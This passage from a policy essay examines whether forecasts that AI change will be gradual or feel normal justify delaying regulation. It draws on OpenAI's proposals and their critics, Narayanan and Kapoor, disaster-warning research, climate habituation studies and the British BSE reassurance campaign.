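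Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Goldman that OpenAI's paper improved on the company's earlier, "floaty" documents, and he liked its ideas on audits and incident reporting. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, objected in *Welcome to the Machine* that the plan was a "monopolistic, statist prescription". Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* advised readers to be suspicious of the company's self-interest but found the plan more comprehensive than anything governments had produced.

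The critics' argument is stronger when they ask who would have to do what, and by when. OpenAI described its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". On audits, it proposed to develop standards, encourage a network of auditors and "prepare for a future" in which some models need auditing, but it did not say what law or event would create that need. Tech Policy Press' *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* described the proposals as largely non-binding. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, told Goldman that senators had heard nearly all of the ideas at nine AI policy forums in 2023 and 2024. She didn't think the ideas were wrong, but she saw a gap between naming solutions and building mechanisms to carry them out.

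Critics also compare the paper with OpenAI's lobbying. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, points to Senate Bill 1047, an earlier California bill that included outside audits, incident reports, whistleblower protection and a public computing cluster. OpenAI opposed the bill and, by his account, lobbied Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, which he did. Salvaggio concedes that the company may have objected to a single state making such rules, or to the details. Calvin raised a second case, in which a political action committee whose biggest donor is OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigned against Alex Bores, the lawmaker who wrote New York's AI safety law.

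This record is better evidence for Leicht's charge than anything in the paper, but "nihilism" is too strong a word. A company that opposes particular bills and proposes vague alternatives is behaving like most regulated industries, and most of those industries do end up with some rules.

*AI progress and recommendations* comes closer to what Leicht describes, because OpenAI there sets out two schools of thought about AI and gives ordinary legislation a small part in its policy for each. If AI develops like earlier technologies, society will have time to adapt and conventional policy tools should work. In that case, OpenAI wants most developers, and almost all uses of AI at around today's capability, to face "minimal additional regulatory burdens". If superintelligence instead arrives at a speed humanity has never seen, OpenAI writes that "we should also not expect typical regulation to be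 able to do much either", and that companies should work closely with the executive branches of several governments.

OpenAI does qualify this. It limits the light regulatory burden to roughly the current level of capability, calls accountability to public institutions the most important consideration, and writes that nobody should deploy superintelligence without being able to control it. But if ordinary regulation works too slowly for a sudden change, one remedy is to pass it beforehand, and OpenAI does not discuss that option.

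### Gradual release as a way to buy time

In 2023 OpenAI argued for gradual change partly because it would allow time for regulation. The company wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that it would release a series of steadily more powerful systems, because "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one". Each release would let people, policymakers and institutions see what the technology did, adapt the economy, and "put regulation in place" while the stakes were still fairly low.

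The reasoning has three steps. Experts have mostly been wrong about AI, so planning "in a vacuum" works badly and society needs experience with real systems. Weaker systems do less damage when they fail, so it is better to get that experience early. Institutions then use what they learn to prepare for the next system.

OpenAI's history complicates the first two steps. In 2019 it delayed the full release of GPT-2, a language model much weaker than today's, out of concern about deceptive or abusive text. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that the company came to see that decision as excessive caution, which it attributed to expecting AGI to arrive in one leap. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, disagreed, arguing that the staged release was already an example of the gradual approach and that the caution was reasonable given what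 people knew at the time. The dispute shows that "gradual release" can mean either putting a system out quickly so that society learns or holding it back while society prepares, and only the latter slows deployment.

The third step works only if institutions do their part. Three years after OpenAI made this argument, Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed the American record in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026). They had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both sides of the AI debate support, such as transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. Congress had had those three years to watch the technology, and much of what it heard came from companies asking for light regulation.

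OpenAI itself also stated a limit to the gradual-release argument. It expected that a transition that starts slowly would still "happen pretty quickly in the final stages", once AI could speed up its own development. Experience with early systems might then be a poor guide to the last ones, and there would be little time to correct a serious mistake. OpenAI therefore wanted independent audits before release, public standards for when to stop a training run, and perhaps an agreement among the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increased the computing power they used. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* returns to the idea and supports an organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when needed. People who cite the gradual-release argument as a reason to relax leave out these safeguards.

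### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor argue more thoroughly that the change will be slow. They accept that AI methods may improve suddenly, but think this matters less than people suppose, because a better method changes the economy only after somebody turns it into a product and organisations rearrange their work around it.

Their main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power barely showed in productivity statistics, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their factories around production lines. They see a similar pattern with AI. One survey found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most did so rarely, and it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. The medical software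 company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was using a doctor's diagnosis to predict the disease.

Because they expect AI to diffuse slowly, they argue for resilience, meaning the capacity to take a shock, limit the damage and recover. They oppose nonproliferation, their term for restricting who may have powerful AI, which includes licences to build or distribute models and bans on models that anyone can download. They argue that such limits are hard to enforce because the knowledge has already spread, and that the limits would concentrate the market in a few firms, so a flaw in one model would reach everything built on it. In their 2026 essay they add that the rules would have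 to grow stricter as models became cheaper to train.

These arguments are compatible with regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor call the choice between regulation and diffusion "a false tradeoff" and support transparency requirements, mandatory reporting of harmful events and protection for whistleblowers. They also write that when AI enters new high-stakes areas, "we can and must regulate". A course page at Aalborg University makes a similar point about Denmark, which could rely more on adapting its existing rules if AI is normal but might need entirely new institutions if it is exceptional.

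Their evidence also undercuts the common argument that slow adoption makes rules unnecessary. They write that regulators often enforce the limits on how fast dangerous uses spread, as the American Food and Drug Administration does when it supervises medical devices. A legislator who cites slow adoption in hospitals as proof that hospitals need no rules is treating an effect of regulation as a reason to do without it.

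The first objection is that slow diffusion doesn't protect anyone from attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor grant this in their 2026 essay, noting that an attacker can do harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt anything, and that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk. They also write that "we don't think the AI transition will be smooth by default". They base their claim about jobs on slow diffusion, but their claim about misuse depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. A listener who hears "normal technology" and concludes that AI-assisted hacking will also build up slowly is applying the argument about jobs to misuse, where Narayanan and Kapoor don't use it.

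A second objection, made by oliviahelens in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, is that AI's impacts may arrive gradually only "at first", though she thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035. She argues that because AI is not normal, the United States must not slow its defensive capabilities while its adversaries speed up their attacks. Someone can therefore reject the calming forecast and still want fewer restraints on American developers.

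Fisher and Severini describe this pattern more generally in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025). They argue that people who expect AGI to transform society and people who doubt it disagree more about how technological change works than about the technology itself. They add that belief in a coming transformation creates pressure to get there first. A critic who hopes to bring about regulation by frightening people could therefore just as easily speed up the race.

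### Alarm that feeds on itself

Some defenders of calm messages care less about whether change will be slow than about how fear affects lawmaking. Their argument draws on the theory in Kuran and Sunstein (1999), *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*. People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily an example comes to mind. An availability cascade begins when attention to a danger makes it seem more plausible, which leads more people to talk about it. Some people come to believe in the danger because others seem to, while some go along to avoid looking callous or odd. Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for activists who try to start such cascades to advance their agendas.

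Their second motive can make a whole group look convinced when hardly anyone is. Suppose one member of a 20-person committee is afraid of AI and says so. The other 19 have private doubts, but the second will voice fear once one colleague has, the third once two have, and so on. All 20 end up calling for an emergency bill. If the second member had waited for two colleagues to speak, the first would have been the only one to voice fear.

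Adam Thierer raised a related worry about information technology in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013). He argued that people often use fear in policy debates to win support for action, and that legislators then regulate in advance on false assumptions. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) applies the idea to AI. It calls 2023 and early 2024 "banner years" for technopanics, which it defines as intense public, political and academic responses to new media or technologies. In *Availability Cascades*, the investor Marc Andreessen quotes H. L. Mencken on politicians who keep the public alarmed with imaginary hobgoblins, and calls the theory of cascades the most important idea he had come across in 20 years.

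The theory supports reassurance less than its admirers suggest, because the mechanism can spread calm as easily as alarm. If the first committee member to speak calls fears of superintelligence childish, 19 worried colleagues may agree with him one after another to avoid looking foolish. Repetition also makes a soothing story easier to recall, and an executive who writes for 600,000 readers is well placed to start one.

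The definition of technopanic has a different weakness. An intense response to a technology may be mistaken or entirely justified, so calling it a panic doesn't show that the fear is unfounded. Kuran and Sunstein are more careful, and write that campaigns to raise alarm may bring social benefits as well as harm. They want to shield civil servants from sudden mass demands for new rules and give the public an easily accessible scientific database on risks. Neither remedy has much to do with calming people. The database would let people check both frightening and soothing claims, but nobody can yet check a chief executive's forecast about the 2030s.

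Sunstein later stressed in *Precautions against What?* (2005) that every side of a decision carries risks and that precautions create hazards of their own. This is a fair warning to anyone who thinks a strict AI law is automatically the safe choice. But delay has hazards too, so the point gives no general support for waiting. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues made a different objection to Sunstein's approach in *Fear of Democracy* (2006), arguing that people's views about risk partly express their values and their picture of a good society. Someone who objects to handing great power to a few AI companies may be making a judgement about power, which neither a scientific database nor an account of smooth curves would answer.

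### A licensing bill under both assumptions

Suppose a legislature is debating a bill that would require companies to get a licence from a new agency before training or releasing any model above a set capability threshold. The bill would take a year to pass, and the agency would need two more years to hire staff and develop its tests, so the requirement would take effect three years after the legislature decided to act. The most important factor is the warning time, meaning the years between the first unmistakable sign of danger and irreversible harm.

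A member who expects gradual change might put the warning time at ten years. She can wait for the warning sign, vote then, and still have a working agency seven years before it is needed. Waiting also lets her write a better bill. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that early rules can lock in categories that soon make no sense, as when a law labels all of insurance or hiring "high-risk", although tasks in those fields range from deciding a claim to reading scanned text. Her expectation of gradual change is therefore a good reason to hold back the licensing clause.

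Her colleague expects a sudden loss of control with six months' warning. If the legislature waited for the warning sign, the licences would come two and a half years too late, so he either votes for the bill now or regards it as useless.

Most members will be unsure which of them is right. Let p be the probability that the warning time is under three years, H the harm that licences would prevent in that case, and C the extra loss from passing the bill now, before anyone knows how to write it well. Waiting is better only if p × H is smaller than C. If H is 20 times C, waiting is better only if p is below 5 per cent. A member who is 90 per cent sure that change will be gradual should then vote for the bill, because the expected loss from waiting is 0.1 × 20C, or 2C. Expecting gradual change justifies delay here only if the member is nearly certain of it, or if H is small compared with C.

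Narayanan and Kapoor would reject this calculation. They argue that nobody has a sound basis for estimating p, because there is no class of similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They also doubt that H is positive. If licensing leaves a few firms running everyone's AI and shuts out independent researchers, it may make a catastrophe worse, and then no value of p would justify it. Much of their disagreement with supporters of licensing is about whether licences work, so it would remain even if both sides fully agreed about speed.

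Another problem for the member who expects gradual change is that her plan depends on a sign everyone will recognise. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of social media suggests that a slow harm may never produce one. When a car fails, investigators can usually trace the harm to the product, but researchers still dispute what social media has done to its users, and regulators have been slow to act. If AI does damage in the same way, she could wait ten years and still not see a clear sign.

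So gradualness is a reason to pass some parts of the bill early. Compulsory incident reports, access for outside evaluators and a small expert staff would produce the evidence she is waiting for. They cost little compared with a licensing regime, and her colleague would want them too, since an agency that already has staff and tests can act much sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor list reporting requirements and government expertise among the measures that help whatever AI turns out to be.

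The legislature could also enact the licensing clause now and leave it dormant until models pass a stated test. OpenAI's April 2026 list proposes a similar trigger for cash, training and wage insurance, which would expand automatically once disruption from AI exceeds defined thresholds. The company did not attach a trigger to its audits, but a legislature could. A trigger works only if officials measure the danger before it overtakes them. If the tested capability doubles every six months, it grows 64-fold during a three-year delay.

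### Slow change and change that feels normal

The licensing example depends on how much time there will be, not on how people will feel. A forecast that change will be slow is directly relevant to when a law should be passed. It supports trial rules, regular review and leaving room to learn, and it can be tested against adoption figures, hours of use and productivity.

"It will feel normal" is much harder to test. Altman supports it partly by predicting that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes. Mowshowitz pointed out that people did those things in 1000 BCE too, so the prediction amounts to little more than saying that people will be alive. A standard met throughout recorded history doesn't help a legislator decide whether to act this year or in ten years.

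The people who make these forecasts combine them in different ways. OpenAI expects capabilities to improve quickly while daily life feels constant. Narayanan expects the effects to come slowly but eventually be very large. In slides for a talk, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, he gives the timescale as "over decades" and sums up the future of work as "Everything will change yet mostly stay the same". In their joint essay, he and Kapoor expect a growing share of people's jobs to consist of controlling AI, which might not feel normal to the people doing it.

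Merging the two forecasts makes the case against regulation look stronger than it is. OpenAI used "normal technology" as the name for one of the two schools of thought it describes, and put its call for minimal new burdens under that name. Narayanan and Kapoor, the researchers who coined the phrase, attach a list of new legal duties to it. A largely admiring review in Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars write about recent work they like, predicted that the label would lead to "constructive misinterpretation". The reviewer added that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws on harms generative AI is already causing, such as deepfakes and misinformation.

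If fast change really will feel normal, the case for some compulsory rules gets stronger. Legislators in democracies often rely on public alarm to learn that something has gone wrong, and people who notice nothing unusual will not be alarmed. Officials would then need other ways of finding out, such as mandatory incident reports and tests by outsiders with access to the models. In *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI itself recommends that companies and governments continually measure AI's effects, but it does not say that companies should be required to take part.

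## What disaster research says about normalcy bias, panic and slow change

Since the 1950s, sociologists have asked people who lived through floods, hurricanes, fires and nuclear accidents what they heard beforehand and when they acted on it. Their answers bear on both sides of the argument over gradualness claims, because normalcy bias could explain why a calm forecast would lead people to put off action, while defenders hope calm forecasts will prevent panic. The comparison with AI is limited because most of these people faced a physical danger that would arrive within hours or days, and none of them had heard a forecast that a technology would feel normal. Research on how people perceive a slowly warming climate comes closer, but it concerns reactions to weather and graphs rather than to a reassuring speaker.

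### Normalcy bias

In *The continuity principle*, Omer and Alon (1994) made normalcy bias, in which people delay protecting themselves because signs of danger look normal to them, part of a wider theory of disaster. As reserve officers in the Israeli army's mental health service, both had helped coordinate the agencies dealing with Gulf War victims. They argued that helpers should try, at every stage of a disaster, to preserve or restore the continuity of people's work, relationships and personal history. They thought two biases get in the way. Normalcy bias leads people to underestimate how likely or extensive a disruption will be, and "abnormalcy bias" leads them to underestimate how well victims can function once it comes.

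Each side of the AI argument could accuse the other of one of these mistakes. Critics think Altman's readers underestimate the disruption. Altman, who expects people to adapt to almost anything, could answer that his critics underestimate this ability. But calling someone's calm a bias assumes that the danger is real. After a flood, researchers know who was wrong to stay at home. Nobody yet knows whether the public is wrong to be calm about superintelligence, so critics who attribute that calm to normalcy bias are assuming what they need to prove.

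The assumption that nothing much will happen is also usually right. In 1990, a day before a hurricane's landfall, forecasters could narrow the location to about 300 miles of coast. According to Mileti and Sorensen (1990), in *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings*, about 80 per cent of the people warned at that point would escape serious effects. A resident who ignored every such warning would be right about four times out of five, and she would learn from experience to ignore the next one.

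### How people act on a warning

Researchers described this kind of delay long before Omer and Alon wrote. In the 1960s the sociologist Thomas Drabek studied how families respond to disaster warnings. Mileti and Peek (2000), in *The social psychology of public response to warnings of a nuclear power plant accident*, cite him for the observation that people who hear a warning go looking for confirmation of it. Mileti and Sorensen reviewed more than 200 studies for the US Federal Emergency Management Agency and arranged what happens as a sequence:

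1. People hear the warning. Some miss it because they are asleep, away from home or out of range of the siren.
2. They understand it, in the sense of attaching some meaning to it. One person hears "flood" and pictures a high wall of water, while another pictures ankle-high runoff.
3. They believe that the warning is real and accurate, or they don't.
4. They apply it to themselves. People who believe a warning may still ignore it if they think it concerns somebody else.
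5. They decide what to do and try to do it. A family may decide to leave and then stay to look for a missing pet.

People check what they have heard at each of these steps. They turn on the television, look out of the window and ring their relatives, which is the main reason telephone lines jam after an emergency warning. Mileti and Sorensen concluded that most people respond to a first warning, and perhaps to a second and a third, by trying to confirm it. In the studies reviewed earlier in Sorensen and Mileti's *Warning and Evacuation* (1988), half of the public received the warning informally from friends and family, and people rarely left at once unless the threat was imminent. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) calls the gap between warning and action "protective action initiation" time. One of its causes is milling, in which people talk to one another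 and look around before they act.

The sequence is only a rough guide, because people skip steps. In Mileti and Sorensen's example, a teenager evacuates to miss school and party with friends in another town. As of 1990, they knew of no study that had tested the whole model at once.

Still, the model is useful for thinking about how much one soothing message could matter. Suppose that 100 households are in danger and that 80 per cent of those who reach each step get past it. About 33 households act. If a reassuring neighbour cuts the share who apply the warning to themselves from 80 to 60 per cent, about 25 act, a quarter fewer. Now suppose that hardly anyone knows what to do, so only one household in ten gets past the final step. About four households act without the neighbour's reassurance and about three with it. The proportional loss is the same, but reassurance now accounts for only one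 of the 97 households that do not act.

Warnings about superintelligence probably resemble the second case. Mileti and Peek insist that a warning must tell people exactly what to do, because some may take "evacuate" to mean going only as far as the front yard. A citizen who fully believes that superintelligence could be catastrophic has no equivalent of evacuation. She can vote or write to her senator, but neither will feel like protection. People may therefore blame executives' calm words for inaction that would have happened anyway.

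### Where a reassuring message could stop the sequence

A claim that change will be gradual could alter what people understand by a warning, leading them to picture superintelligence as something like an ankle-high flood. It bears most directly on the fourth step, in which people decide whether the warning applies to them. Someone who accepts that AI will transform the world but expects her own days to go on much as before has believed the warning without applying it to herself.

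Telling people that change will be gradual also makes the danger seem less imminent, and people leave at once when they think danger is close. People in a town that expects a flood tonight have to stop milling (checking with others before they act) by this evening. No one has a date for superintelligence, so people can reasonably go on gathering opinions for years.

Reassurance can also work when people check whether a warning is true. Mileti and Peek note that people are harder to convince of a flood warning on a sunny day, or when they don't see their neighbours leaving. Most people rarely see signs of danger from AI around them. Someone who reads an alarming article about superintelligence might see colleagues working as usual, then read that Altman, the head of the best-known AI company, expects life to feel manageable. Altman's words are only part of what reassures that person, and perhaps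 the smaller part.

Officials may also delay when experts disagree. As Hurricane Alicia approached Texas in 1983, the local weather office warned that the storm could turn north and hit Galveston, while the National Hurricane Center concentrated on a landfall further south. City officials played down the danger, and by the time the storm turned it was too late to evacuate. A legislator who hears one expert predict catastrophe and another predict smooth progress may likewise wait for them to agree. But Mileti and Sorensen give other reasons for the decision in Galveston. Officials thought there was too little time to get everyone out, and the mayor may have reacted against pressure from the state governor. These other reasons make it hard to isolate the effect of a calm forecast on one city over a few days, and it will be much harder to isolate that effect on Congress over several years.

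### Leaving and staying at Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted, and the governor advised only some of the people nearby to leave. According to Mileti and Peek, more than ten times as many people left as the authorities had advised to go. In a telephone survey for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 83 per cent of those who left cited confusing and conflicting information as a reason. People can misjudge their own motives, and confusion may have been one reason among several, but these residents did not treat unclear information as a reason to wait.

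Mileti and Peek's example of an inconsistent warning is an announcement that radioactive material may escape but nobody should worry. Altman's 2025 essay is somewhat inconsistent in the same way, since he listed alignment as unsolved but expected the change to feel manageable. If Three Mile Island is a guide, this inconsistency could raise alarm. However, Mileti and Peek also cite a University of Minnesota study of natural disasters in which vague warnings led families to do nothing. People may flee an invisible danger like radiation but wait to see a flood for themselves, though this is a guess. Even if it is right, it is unclear which of the two AI resembles.

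Other researchers found that people who knew someone at Metropolitan Edison, the plant's operator, were more likely to stay. Of the findings in these studies, this is the closest to the effect that critics attribute to Altman, because insiders' calm may have spread to people who trusted them. Those people may also have stayed because they knew more about reactors or depended on the plant for their living.

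Telling people that they are safe can be a proper part of a warning. Mileti and Peek advise officials to name the streets at risk and to tell people elsewhere that they are safe and why, since needless evacuees can block the roads for those who must leave. Mileti and Sorensen credit such detail for the low death toll from Hurricane Hugo in 1989, when thousands of people evacuated, thousands sheltered at home and thousands did nothing, and most of them chose correctly. Good reassurance gives a place, a time and a reason that people can check. Altman's forecast gives readers much less to check. A defender of the forecast who wanted to calm people responsibly would say which dangers are remote, on what evidence, and what would change the assessment.

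Reassurance can also backfire. When a possible strike by tanker drivers raised fears of panic buying at British petrol stations, the psychologist John Drury argued in the University of Sussex's *Don't say 'don't panic'* (2012) that people who hear "don't panic" conclude there must be something to be anxious about, and that the phrase breeds mistrust. This was an expert's comment rather than a measurement, though Mowshowitz's response to Altman's essay fits it well.

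### Panic is rare

Disaster researchers use "panic" to mean flight or other fear-driven behaviour without regard for others or for consequences. In everyday speech it can mean any strong alarm. Clarke (2002), in *Panic*, reviewed about 50 years of evidence on panic in the researchers' sense and concluded that people rarely behave this way, even when terrified.

One of Clarke's cases is the 1977 fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky, which the sociologist Norris Johnson investigated. Roughly 1,200 people were in the Cabaret Room, which had three exits. When the staff told customers to leave, most of them filed calmly towards the two side exits. A few went to the front, met smoke and fire, and came back. Some people screamed and pushed once smoke poured in, and some jumped over tables, but few trampled others to save themselves. The fire killed 165 people. Clarke thinks that panic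 probably caused none of the deaths, and that more people would have survived if they had felt a sense of urgency sooner.

That last judgement is evidence for normalcy bias and against panic. People died in this fire because alarm came too late and they stayed calm, which is the opposite of the common worry that shouting "fire" in a theatre will cause a deadly panic.

Clarke quotes E. L. Quarantelli, co-founder of the Disaster Research Center in the United States, who after nearly 700 field studies could cite only "a very few marginal instances of anything that could be called panic behavior". This is one expert's summary of his own centre's work, and Clarke concedes that nobody has statistical evidence from a full survey of disasters. Mileti and Peek agree, and say panic occurs only in rare conditions. People must be in a closed space with an immediate and clear source of death, and must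 see an escape route that obviously won't let everyone out in time, which is not the situation of a voter reading about superintelligence.

### Officials who fear panic

Officials often expect panic anyway. During Hurricane Carla in 1961, the Texas state government decided not to issue a general evacuation warning, partly because it feared panic, and left the decision to local governments. *Fear of Fear* (2003), a column on risk communication, uses the term "panic panic" for the state officials get into when they wrongly judge that the public is about to lose control. It leads them into unwise attempts to soothe everyone.

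Clarke and Chess (2008), in *Elites and Panic*, argue that powerful people may fear that the public will panic, cause the public to panic, or panic themselves. They draw on many examples, including their own research on the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, and call their argument "evocative, not definitive".

This work weakens one argument for reassuring the public about AI, that company leaders should keep their forecasts mild because people can't handle frightening ones. Field research mostly contradicts that belief about people. Clarke warns that the assurances it leads to, such as "Everything is under control", breed distrust. The US Army gave such assurances while it was destroying its chemical weapons, including after accidental releases of mustard gas and sarin, and researchers at the University of Arizona found that many people did not trust its promises. In a real emergency,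 the public might not believe the Army. Nothing in Altman's statements shows that he softened his forecasts out of fear of panic, so this criticism applies more to a defence that others make for him than to anything he has said.

Field research on disasters does not reduce the worry about hasty laws, because legislators who pass a bad AI bill are in no physical danger, have weeks or months to act, and follow the usual procedures. Clarke attributes orderly evacuations to people following ordinary social rules even in disasters. Such rules also drive the availability cascades that Kuran and Sunstein described, as when people try not to look callous. The same rules that keep a crowd orderly could therefore help lead a legislature to pass a foolish law. Clarke accepts that "moral panics" happen, and mentions overreactions to witches, drugs and sex.

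Two of these findings help the defence. At Three Mile Island thousands of people made orderly choices that seemed sensible to each of them, and the resulting evacuation was more than ten times larger than officials had recommended. That evacuation is a closer analogy for overregulation than a stampede is. And if Clarke and Chess are right that people in power sometimes panic, legislators may panic too. But neither finding supports vague reassurance as the remedy. Most evacuees at Three Mile Island complained of conflicting information, and clearer facts would have helped them more than a calmer tone.

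Mileti and Sorensen found little evidence that false alarms about disasters make people ignore later warnings. People who prefer calm forecasts sometimes cite this "cry wolf" effect, arguing that false alarms use up public trust. Mileti and Peek think the effect can occur when officials repeatedly sound sirens and never explain the mistake, but that a well-explained false alarm may make people more aware of the hazard. A researcher who predicted upheaval by 2025 would do better to explain publicly why it didn't happen than to say nothing.

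### Weather that people stop mentioning

Unlike a forecast flood, AI is already changing, a little every month, and people may stop noticing. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) measured how quickly people stop noticing unusual temperatures. The researchers collected 2.18 billion tweets posted by 12.8 million users in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and used keywords to find the ones about weather. They compared each county's weekly temperature with its 1981–1990 average for that time of year. They then estimated how the number of weather tweets varied with the size of the difference and with how often the county had seen similar differences in the previous 15 years, allowing for rain, humidity, cloud, season and the number of Twitter users. Because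 some places had warmed or cooled more than others, they could compare people who experienced the same temperature but whose counties had different temperature histories.

Moore and colleagues found that people at first commented more when a cold week was 3°C colder than the old average. After a county had experienced more than five years of such cold, the extra comments stopped. Extra comments about unusual heat in humid places faded even faster, though the researchers estimated that effect less precisely. They calculated that people judge the weather against what they experienced between two and eight years earlier, giving the most weight to the most recent years in that period.

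Moore and colleagues also found that extreme temperatures made tweets that didn't mention the weather more negative in tone, and that this effect persisted after five to ten years of continuous exposure. This bears on Altman's point that people have got used to AI. The people in this study got used to the cold in the sense that they stopped talking about it, but there was no sign that they were coping with it any better.

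A moving baseline can hide a steady trend almost completely. Suppose a region warms by 0.05°C a year and its residents compare each year with the weather four years before. After 80 years the region is 4°C warmer than at the start, but each year has felt only 0.2°C warmer than normal. Moore and colleagues applied the baseline they had estimated to 40 climate simulations of a high-emissions century. Measured against that baseline, temperatures were only slightly above normal on average, and they were below normal in 26 per cent of years.

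People can get used to a change without noticing it only if the change is slow compared with their memories. If some measure of AI capability doubles every year, it grows 16-fold in four years, the span over which people failed to notice the warming. Someone who compared this year's systems with those of four years earlier could hardly miss the difference. If people still find AI unremarkable, either they update their idea of normal much faster for AI than for weather, or they aren't looking at what the systems can do. Mowshowitz suspected the second. If he is right, habituation is a poor explanation for public calm, and a demonstration might quickly disturb that calm.

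Moore and colleagues suggest that fading attention could reduce the chances of climate legislation, because policy tends to advance when the public focuses on a problem. But they call the link between remarkable weather and support for climate policy "not straightforward". In their one test of it, a simple comparison across counties, recent unusual temperatures were associated with stronger belief in climate change. They also expect storms, droughts and wildfires to be harder to get used to than average temperatures. A sudden, visible harm that draws public and political attention, known as a focusing event, may therefore undo years of habituation. Attacks by AI agents on other companies' computers are more like such events than like unusually warm weather.

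### Smooth curves and yes-or-no records

How fast a change seems to people also depends on how it is displayed. Liu, Snell and colleagues tested this in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, July 2025), using a fictional town known for winter skating. In the first experiment, 799 people each saw one graph covering 1939 to 2019. Half saw the town's average winter temperature, and half saw whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers paired each temperature graph with a lake graph that had an equally strong trend.

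On a scale from 1 to 10, people who saw the lake record rated the impact of climate change on the town at 7.5 on average, against 6.6 for people who saw temperatures, a modest gap of about 0.4 standard deviations. People who saw only the lake record even perceived a larger rise in temperature than people who saw the temperatures. The gap in perceived impact appeared again in a replication with 440 people, in a version with 301 people that added a trend line to the temperature graph, and in an experiment with 247 people that used real records of lakes and temperatures.

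A second experiment, with 398 people, helps to explain why. Of those who saw the lake record, 73 per cent said the data contained a sudden shift, compared with 56 per cent of those who saw temperatures. Neither did, because the researchers had generated both sets of data with a constant rate of change. People who thought they saw a shift rated the impact higher (7.65) than those who did not (6.7).

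Liu and colleagues then showed that an ideal statistical reasoner would be prone to the same illusion. Their model assumes that the data changed abruptly in some year and calculates the probability that each year was the break. It treats temperatures as scattered around an average, so it can attribute a slow drift to ordinary scatter. In a yes-or-no record, the chance of a freeze also determines how much the record varies, so there is no separate measure of scatter. The model therefore tends to treat a drift in the lake record as a change in that chance, and concentrates the probability of a break on a few years.

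Altman's "one smooth curve" is like the temperature graph, and a list of AI firsts, such as the first system to pass for a person in conversation or the first to break into another company's network, is like the lake record. Both can describe the same progress accurately, so a leader who chooses the curve may make the change seem smaller without saying anything false, and a critic who chooses the list may make it seem more sudden than it was. The participants who saw a sudden shift were wrong about the data. Their higher rating of the impact can't be judged right or wrong, because the town was made up and had no true impact to compare it with.

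The smooth graph didn't make people calm, since those who saw it still rated the impact at 6.6 out of 10. Liu and colleagues did not test whether the extra 0.9 points from the lake record made anyone want a law.

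## Past cases in which officials reassured the public or overreacted

The people who looked at graphs of a frozen lake had nothing at stake, but inquiries and courts in Britain, Italy and Japan have examined cases in which officials reassured people whose lives were in danger. Investigators could question ministers and engineers and read internal papers, so they sometimes established what officials knew at the time. Two cases in which officials may have overreacted are also relevant, because a defender of calm forecasts can fairly ask what harm alarm has done.

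### British beef

British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease"), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in 1986. An MP later pointed out in the British parliament that ministers had known since 24 February 1988 that some civil servants worried about a link between BSE and human health, and that the public had not heard about those worries (Hansard, 2001). For years the government told people that beef was safe. In March 1996 it announced that BSE was the probable cause of a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease in humans. The new form has since killed nearly 180 people in Britain.

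Lord Phillips led a three-member inquiry into the BSE affair, which reported in October 2000. According to The Irish Times' *Ministers, civil servants misled public on dangers*, the inquiry found that the government "did not lie to the public". Ministers and officials sincerely believed the risk was remote and were preoccupied with preventing alarm, so they kept calling beef safe without explaining that BSE might pass to people. The inquiry called this campaign of reassurance, which misled the public, "a mistake".

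The people who gave the assurances had better information than those who heard them. The Independent quotes the inquiry's finding that many who could see the risk objectively still felt that it would never happen. This resembles normalcy bias in people whose job was to look for danger. The inquiry also found that advisory committees had repeatedly watered down their assessments for fear of alarming the public. Ministers who relied on those committees may therefore have received a milder account of the danger than the scientists would have given.

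The government made binding rules while it was reassuring people. In 1988 it banned the feeding of cattle remains to cattle, and in 1989 it banned brain, spinal cord and some other cattle organs from human food. Enforcement went badly wrong, which the same MP said Phillips had linked to the political desire for a "culture of deregulation". Reassurance may have made this worse, since a slaughterhouse inspector who keeps hearing that beef is safe has less reason to check that all the spinal cord is gone. But a government keen on deregulation might have enforced the rules weakly even if it had told the public everything.

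It is also hard to say how many people the assurances harmed. The human disease takes years to appear, so many of its victims probably ate contaminated beef in the 1980s, some of them before any minister had said anything about it. Someone who gave up beef in 1990 after a frank warning might already have been infected. According to the trade publication Just Food, Britain created the Food Standards Agency in response to the crisis. So the government that had tried to prevent alarm helped to bring about a stronger regulator, though only after people had died.

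### The earthquake at L'Aquila

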